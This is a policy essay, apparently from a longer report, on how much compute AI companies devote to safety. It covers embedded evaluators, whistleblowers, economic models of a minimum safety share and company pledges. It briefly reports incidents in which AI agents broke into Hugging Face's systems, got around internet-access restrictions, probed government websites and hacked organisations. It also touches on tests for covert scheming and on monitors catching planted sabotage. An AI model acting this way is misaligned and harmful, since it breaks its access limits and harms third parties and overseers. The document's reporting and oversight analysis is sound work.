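An evaluator embedded in a company can check whether its logs and accounts match the work people actually do. The evaluator might read a project's code, talk to the engineers and notice that a "robustness" team spends most of its time improving benchmark scores.

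The usual argument for embedding evaluators is about danger more than budgets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. By then a dangerous model may have been working inside the company for months. The risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Apollo Research says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

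In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By December, Anthropic had fulfilled much of its commitment and OpenAI had begun a narrower version.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that the team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The last exclusion would matter when auditing a safety share, because much capability research consists of changes to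 the architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the published terms of four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks and safety practices across the company | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
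| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

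METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope will be narrower than METR proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an auditor.

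These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's evaluators may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The same report quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

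OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise says that Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out where the evaluators could not look.

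Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. In a post the following month, he says he thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect. This seems right, and it implies that goodwill alone won't close the gap. A law could help by setting the terms of access and the penalties for leaks, so that neither has to be negotiated each time.

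The companies also choose their evaluators, and some of those evaluators have other reasons to please them. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it has accepted model access and free usage from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the compute costs.

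The main obstacle is a shortage of evaluators who understand frontier research well enough to judge it and don't depend on the industry for their next job. Paying them is a smaller problem. Even if each evaluator cost $1 million a year, a team of six would cost the company in the example 0.024 percent of its spending.

Embedded evaluators have so far concentrated on the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, and none of the assignments OpenAI has announced is an audit of its safety budget. But their work could be extended to include such an audit. The AI Futures Project lists compute allocation among the things companies could share with outside assessors, and says many have begun giving METR information of this kind. Anthropic considers information about its compute too commercially sensitive to publish, but says evaluators can study the evidence in private and publish their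 conclusions. An evaluator could in the same way confirm that a company had met a 10 percent floor without releasing any logs.

The public would then have to trust the evaluator, who may in turn have to trust the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal monitoring and a survey of how staff use the models. A company could deceive an evaluator most easily by controlling material like this, for example by choosing which projects to summarise. Direct access to the job logs would make that harder.

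### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that no record contains, such as why a project began and how the company plans to use the results. If a manager tells a team to describe its capability work as safety research, the team is the best source of evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, provided the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, but it would prefer to have auditors as well.

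The reasoning is that large-scale cheating needs many participants. Suppose a company diverts a tenth of its chips and 50 people know about it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 23 percent. The true chances are probably lower, because real employees share managers, friends and often shares in the company, so they don't decide independently. But a company with something to hide would still have reason to restrict who can see its compute allocation, and a regulator should be suspicious if very few people can.

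Confidential interviews are important for the same reason, and METR has proposed that developers allow them. OpenAI is currently more restrictive. According to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule offers some protection against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

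Employees may also fear for their jobs. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI recently fired three people who worked on safety, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The report doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three, so it doesn't prove retaliation, but the firings could still discourage colleagues from talking to an auditor.

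Whistleblowing costs a regulator little until a report arrives. Investigating a report can be expensive, and some reports will be wrong. For example, a researcher who lost a dispute over chips to another project may sincerely believe that project wasn't about safety. Whistleblowing works best for detecting deliberate fraud, and it will do little when even the people working on a project can't tell whether it counts as safety work.

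### Publishing the work

Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, auditors would check only that the company had published the results and nearly all of the code, so they would not have to classify the work. The group credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

The rule could strongly discourage disguised capability research. Suppose a company could discover a better training method with $50 million of compute, and that being the only one to have it would be worth $200 million. The company would gain $150 million by keeping the method secret. If it has to publish the method, its rivals will adopt it too, and the advantage may shrink to the $20 million the company can earn by using the method a few weeks earlier. It would then lose $30 million on the project.

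Companies could still get around the rule. They could delay publication, or release code that omits the practical knowledge needed to make it work. A company could also do the early, uncertain stages of a capability project on its safety compute and then finish the project in private, so that rivals see only a vague idea of the method. And a published method may not help everyone equally, since smaller rivals couldn't use one that only works with 100,000 chips.

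Publication also doesn't show how much compute the work used. A company could publish a hundred papers that used 1 percent of its chips and claim they used 10 percent. Auditors therefore need job logs too, and the AI Futures Project proposes giving them full access to the original records of the safety work.

The most serious drawback is that the research may become less relevant. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company required to publish every line of code might keep its latest production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would have to test a new monitoring system on an older or simplified model, without knowing whether it works on the one the company runs. The Hugging Face attack involved agents inside OpenAI, the kind of setting that a strict publication rule would discourage researchers from studying.

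The group therefore proposes a compromise in which publication is the default, with exceptions approved in advance for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask third-party auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases, and the auditors would have to make sure that any progress in capability still became public. This would keep more of the research relevant, but the auditors would have to recognise progress in capability, which is the judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. They would have to do so only for the requested exceptions, rather than for every project.

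The publication rule also suits some kinds of safety work much better than others. A company can't publish the details of its security without helping thieves, or explain exactly how its misuse filters work without helping people evade them. Some dangerous-capability tests contain information that would help an attacker. In the example, the company could count only the $300 million of alignment research and at most the $400 million of testing. If a law required 10 percent of the research budget and counted only published work, the company would have to spend at least $300 million more. If private auditors could count its security spending, it would already comply.

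## What economic models say a larger safety share would achieve

No minimum safety share is in force, so nobody can measure the effects of one. Economists have instead built models by making assumptions about how progress and danger respond to compute, then calculating the results. Gan's working paper of November 2026 comes closest to the question. It models one company during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

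### How Gan's model works

The company starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps this split throughout, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

Capability advances at the following pace:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so capability research gets x × K. F is how capable the models are, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. φ(F) is how productive research is with models of that capability. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models do research faster. The exponent ε, the elasticity, determines how strongly the pace responds to compute.

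Gan sets ε at one half, so the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. A company that halves its research share multiplies its pace by √½, or about 0.71. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute stayed constant, but the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge reduces all later danger in proportion. At the 5 percent share, about eight months of safety work halves that danger.

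The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Every month with a risky model in use adds to this danger, and so does every gain in capability, however slowly it comes. A company that advances more slowly therefore spends more months with risky models in use, but it also knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous ones.

A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from the company's services during the takeoff, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the risk that a rival overtakes the company.

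### From 75 to 51 percent

The table shows what the regulator can achieve by taking compute only from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent in every row, so no model is delayed.

| Rule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until F reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% when F reaches 0.5 | 51% |

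Under the constant share, customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, because Gan assumes they give up the least valuable uses first. Spending the safety compute early works better for two reasons. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less value when chips are taken from them early, since the company has fewer chips and its models are weaker. "Early" is relative, because on Gan's timetable F reaches 0.3 only after about 12 of the 18 months.

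The 75 percent is an assumption. Gan takes it from an example by the AI Futures Project, which gave a concrete number but said it was highly uncertain about it. If the starting figure is 25 percent, the best rule leaves 14 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the rule leaves about 5. The rule removes about half of the accumulated danger in each case, whatever the starting figure.

The halving depends on another judgment from the same example, that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, the best rule leaves a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. Gan also considers a case where safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is unchanged. The risk at full speed is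 then 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it by about one percentage point.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger instead continued at its final level and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the same constant share would result in a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

The model also has only one company and one planner. The company has no aims of its own, obeys the rule exactly and buys the same number of chips whatever the rule costs it. A real developer would look for ways around the rule, and its rivals would react. The 51 percent therefore describes what a well-run rule could do if the AI Futures guess about how well safety research works is roughly right, and is not a forecast.

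### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety removes about 25 percent more danger than taking that point from customers, because slower capability progress gives safety knowledge time to build up. But it also delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, so customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff ends.

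If customers can use those chips as soon as the takeoff ends, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying the end then loses more value than taking safety compute from customers. If the chips suit only training, customers gain little from an early finish, and taking the compute from capability research loses less value. The two losses are equal when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

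With the 11.5 percent limit, letting the regulator cut capability research as well as customers' compute lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. It matters more when society will accept larger losses. If customers could lose 69 percent of the value of their services, taking compute only from them would leave a 30 percent risk. Cutting capability research too would reduce that to 21 percent if customers can use the freed chips, and to 14.5 percent if they can't.

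In Gan's model, capability spillovers unexpectedly justify a larger safety share. Gan considers a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, the ratio the AI Futures Project assumes. The regulator must fix the safety share before learning whether this is true. If it is, a share of 14.5 percent leaves a risk of 58.7 percent, whereas a regulator who knew about the spillover could have reduced the risk to about 53 percent. The spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less than expected and the regulator could have required more safety research. Not knowing how productive safety research is matters less, adding at most about 0.3 percentage points of risk in the cases without spillovers.

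In Gan's model, spillovers are a reason to require a larger share because the regulator's goal is to limit customers' losses. If a regulator mainly wants to slow AI down, as the AI Futures Project does, the same spillovers undo part of the slowdown.

### When a constant share slows progress

The AI Futures Project put its 70 and 25 percent floors into a forecasting model, applying them from the start of the takeoff. The projected takeoff is longer, but the group complains that most of the extra time comes early, before AI models can help much with safety research.

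Gan's pace equation shows why this happens. If the equivalent of 10 percent of compute drives capability, counting spillovers, instead of 50 percent, progress starts at about 45 percent of full speed. It recovers to about 80 percent by the end, because the delayed company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. The takeoff lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and more than nine of the ten extra months fall in the first half of the capability scale. The second half takes less than four months, compared with three at full speed.

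Another AI Futures proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group projects that this rule would allow faster progress than the floors when AI capability is low and slower progress when it is high, which is when the group wants the delay.

Gan's case for early spending is partly compatible with this criticism, since a regulator could buy safety knowledge early and slow down late. But when the regulator in Gan's model is allowed to cut capability research, the best rules make most of those cuts early too, which is the opposite of what AI Futures favors.

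The disagreement depends on how much AI will help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive but do nothing for safety research. Gan calculates that the advantage of spending early, relative to serving customers, can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive during the takeoff. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety research would easily pass that threshold, although this alone would not guarantee a reversal. The baseline's assumption that AI does nothing for safety research is hard to defend, since researchers use the same coding models for both kinds of research.

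### Companies that race

Gan leaves out competition, which is the main reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

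When the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. They do so because a company that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused.

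The model also suggests that rules could help even if they don't reach every competitor. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, rivals should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed. In the simplest models of a race, rivals would instead take advantage of that company's restraint. A legal minimum is more convincing than a promise because the company can't drop it when the race gets close. The model can't show whether a Chinese developer would respond this way to an American law.

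Giving companies more resources always brings AGI forward. It lowers the risk when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. This is a reason to be cautious about subsidies, since a company that receives public money for safety may move its own money to speed. A minimum safety share limits this shift, as long as companies can't relabel other work as safety.

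### How much a whole society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the economy rather than a single company. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. This calculation counts only people alive today.

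How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level averages above 8 percent and is at least 1 percent in most cases. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

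These percentages look too high. Jones values eliminating the removable half of the risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP. The March 2025 version seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of income. The baseline spending also exceeds its benefit, since $85,000 per person would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life.

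The broader argument holds if the risk is greater. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the same $85,000 would buy a reduction in risk worth $125,000.

Even then, the result is little guide to what share a company should spend. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than ten times the total budget of a company that spends $25 billion. Most of that money would have to come from taxpayers or an industry levy. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

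### Which assumptions matter and which could be measured

Some of the numbers behind Gan's results are in company records, and others are little more than guesses.

| Assumption | Gan's baseline | Effect of a different value | Can it be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above 64%, research is the cheaper source of safety compute; below 42%, customers are | Yes, from accounts and job logs |
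| Elasticity of research pace | 0.5 | Below 0.31, research is the cheaper source; above 0.85, customers are | Partly, by comparing research compute with progress |
| Value of extra compute to customers | Grows with the square root of compute | If it levels off faster, research becomes the cheaper source | Partly, from prices and demand |
| Capability spillover | None | A fifth makes a larger safety share affordable | Partly, by expert review of projects |
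| Productivity of safety research | Eight months halves the danger | Decides how much any safety share achieves | Hardly |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | Scales the final risk but doesn't change the cheaper source | No |

The share of compute spending that goes to research changes quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent for the first half of 2026 also includes spending on free users, so its research share could still be below 64 percent.

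Evidence on customer demand also favours taking compute from capability research. A 1 percent change in the price of using language models changes short-run demand by slightly more than 1 percent. In Gan's framework, this implies that the value of extra compute levels off much faster than the baseline assumes, so the harm to customers grows quickly with each further cut to the compute that serves them. Demand may respond more over several years, which would weaken this argument. Still, the measurable assumptions mostly support taking the compute for a safety floor from capability research, as the AI Futures floors do.

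Whether a minimum share is worthwhile depends most on how productive safety research is, which is among the hardest factors to measure. Gan proposes tracking how much particular safety work reduces assessors' estimates of the danger. For example, an evaluator could plant sabotage in a company's code before and after a research project and count how often the company's monitors catch it. If the catch rate rose from 80 to 90 percent, the project would have halved the number of missed attempts. How much that lowers the chance of losing control of a much more capable model would still be a matter of judgment.

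## What AI companies have pledged and done on safety resources

The closest real example of a minimum safety share is probably a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company had set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control future AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week.

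### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge applied to the compute it had secured by July 2023, not to compute it acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then (an invented figure) and its total doubled every year. The pledge would cover 2,000 chips. Three years later, OpenAI would have 80,000 chips and could keep its promise in full while devoting only 2.5 percent of them to safety.

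The wording also did not specify how much the team would get each year. According to a source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the example, the team would have 2,000 chips throughout at 20 percent a year, and 500 at 5 percent. "Secured" was also vague, since a company may have contracts for chips that will not arrive for a year or more.

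### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. These sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

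All these sources were anonymous, and Kahn cites no internal records. But Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. This person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

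According to Tech Brew's summary of a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, the team got around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That is far below 20 percent, and also below 5 percent a year. But it fits the third interpretation, in which the team would get very little until the final year. On that interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because the four years run until July 2027. I doubt many readers of the announcement understood it this way.

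The sources disagree about when the team's compute shortages began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortages went back to the team's first days. By both accounts, the team had to bargain for compute like any other, and the public promise helped little.

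OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They thanked him, said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to control much more capable ones. That change of priorities may be reasonable, but it does not explain what happened to the promised compute.

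About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI closed it and reassigned them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would merge the team's work into its broader research. OpenAI could in principle have counted these people's later chip time towards the 20 percent, and outsiders could not have known whether it did. Many safety researchers left the company. That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

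### Why nobody could check the promise

Outsiders could not test the promise without knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the promise did not include that figure. It also set no minimum for any year, so the company could answer every complaint by saying that the rest would come later. It did not specify the kind of chip either, so OpenAI could have counted its oldest hardware in full.

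The executives who made the promise also controlled the quarterly budget, and no one independent reviewed their decisions. Employees could have warned the public, but OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company would fix it. But even an unused threat can deter people, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

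OpenAI could instead have made a promise that outsiders could check, for example by committing a stated number of computing operations to the team every quarter and paying an auditor to publish the total. This would have reduced its flexibility somewhat, and there can be good reasons to move compute elsewhere, such as an experiment that fails early. The company could still have moved the compute, but it would have had to disclose this publicly.

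### What companies devote to safety now

Anthropic has published a figure for safety's share of its research compute, which is more useful than any figure the 20 percent promise produced. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent.

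Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. If, for example, another 6 percent of research compute fell into this category, counting half of it as safety work would raise safety's share to 9 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 12 percent.

The 6 percent figure also covers only one week, which a single large experiment could distort, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for the jobs. It measures only compute, which misses part of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Anthropic plans regular publication, which would at least solve the single-week problem.

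The figure is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, and it covers safety work beyond monitoring. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, misdescribes it as 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring".

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate safety's share of its total compute. The company filed them publicly on October 26 in an S-1, the registration statement for its initial public offering. Gan used this filing for the figure that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the spending down further, partly by estimate.

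| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $119 million (5%) | $640 million (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Free users therefore account for at most 7 of the 73 percentage points. The remaining 66 percent is just above the 64 percent at which, in Gan's model, it is better to take safety compute from capability research than from customers. But the 66 percent includes the staff's everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the research share alone could still be below 64 percent.

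If safety received 6 percent of the $5.93 billion, it got about $360 million in six months, or 4 percent of all compute spending. This is a rough estimate because it applies the share from one week in July to the previous six months and treats all internal use as research. By this estimate, Anthropic would fall slightly short of the AI Futures Project's proposed starting floor of 5 percent and would need about six times as much safety compute to reach 25 percent. Devoting a third of research compute to safety, similar to what Bengio and colleagues propose, would take nearly $2 billion every six months. They count a wider range of work, so Anthropic may be closer to their target than this comparison implies.

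Anthropic's S-1 has no line for safety spending. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as a whole, not by workload, so it may not have the records to produce one. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, which Altman has said will not happen this year, so the public has no comparable accounts for it. Outside estimates of OpenAI's research spending do not separate out safety research.

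Other measures, including publication counts, are weaker still. When companies announce that they are moving staff to safety, they seldom say how many people worked on it before. Outside scorecards mostly measure conduct. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade developers, and no company scored above a C+ in the December 2025 edition. A company can earn credit in the index for a well-written safety policy without disclosing how many people carry it out.

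### What changed in 2026

Incidents prompted both of OpenAI's training pauses. Ghaffary reports that the company paused some training after finding in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says that it restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28. In late September it paused more training. The Press Trust of India attributed the second pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

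On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI acted because of the model's unauthorised behaviour, so this decision too was a response to evidence of danger rather than to a legal duty.

A pause in capability research can raise the share of a company's chips used for safety without giving safety researchers any more chips. If a company uses 6 chips for safety and 94 for capability research, then switches off half of the 94, safety's share of the chips in use rises from 6 to 11 percent. A law would have to measure the share over a whole year, or also set a minimum amount, to prevent companies from meeting a required safety share this way.

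In August, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A few weeks earlier, on July 30, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The timing suggests that the disclosure and the move are connected but does not prove it. Reliability and privacy also matter to paying customers, so a strict definition of safety work would exclude part of the move.

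The larger change came in November, when Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and moved more than 100 people to safety and security. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. He described it as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard. No law required the delay, and competition was a reason against it, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

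I don't think the denial means that events played no part. Mathur also reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company that finds that many can conclude that it needs better security even if nothing has been stolen. The delay also followed months of incidents at several developers, even if none of them directly caused it.

Faster progress is another likely reason. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review in which METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, responded on November 5 that new safety and security measures would follow in the coming weeks as AI kept improving quickly. If work that used to take a year now takes six months, a six-week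 delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved.

The delay may also have been planned for some time. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the October filing already disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, though this could have been a different delay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay, with no matching promise from a rival, is some evidence that Anthropic would slow down on its own, but it is minor compared with a business plan that, as thezvi reads it, depends on AI that improves itself.

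Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account, although OpenAI then delivered a narrower version. This pressure probably works best for practices that recruits can see. A rival could announce a matching safety budget without spending the money, and few recruits could tell before they joined.

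### Whether the laws changed resources or documents

The clearest effect of California's SB 53 at Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document the law requires. The company published it in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. It said in its announcement that the new framework would be used to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy would remain its own view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

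A company may keep a separate voluntary safety policy to give itself room to try things that may not work, because lawyers will remove the ambitious sentences from a policy if every sentence can lead to a fine. But the separation also lets the company decide which of its promises the law can enforce. Suppose Anthropic promised to spend 10 percent of its research compute on safety. It could drop the promise without breaking SB 53's rule on frameworks if the promise were in the voluntary policy, but if it were in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have to keep it or publicly amend the framework first.

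There is little evidence that SB 53 led companies to shift staff or compute to safety. Anthropic said the law formalised practices that responsible developers already followed. If so, it probably changed little at Anthropic, though it may have had more effect at companies with weaker practices. A test would compare safety's share of resources before and after January 2026, but the 6 percent figure dates from July, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent for 2025.

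The changes that did affect resources in 2026 went beyond what the law required. SB 53 does not require developers to delay training, admit embedded evaluators or publish how they divide their compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, covers internal controls, independent auditing and board oversight, but as Gan points out, it does not set an amount of compute for safety research either. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards legislation, so the prospect of a future law may have influenced the company more than existing law did.

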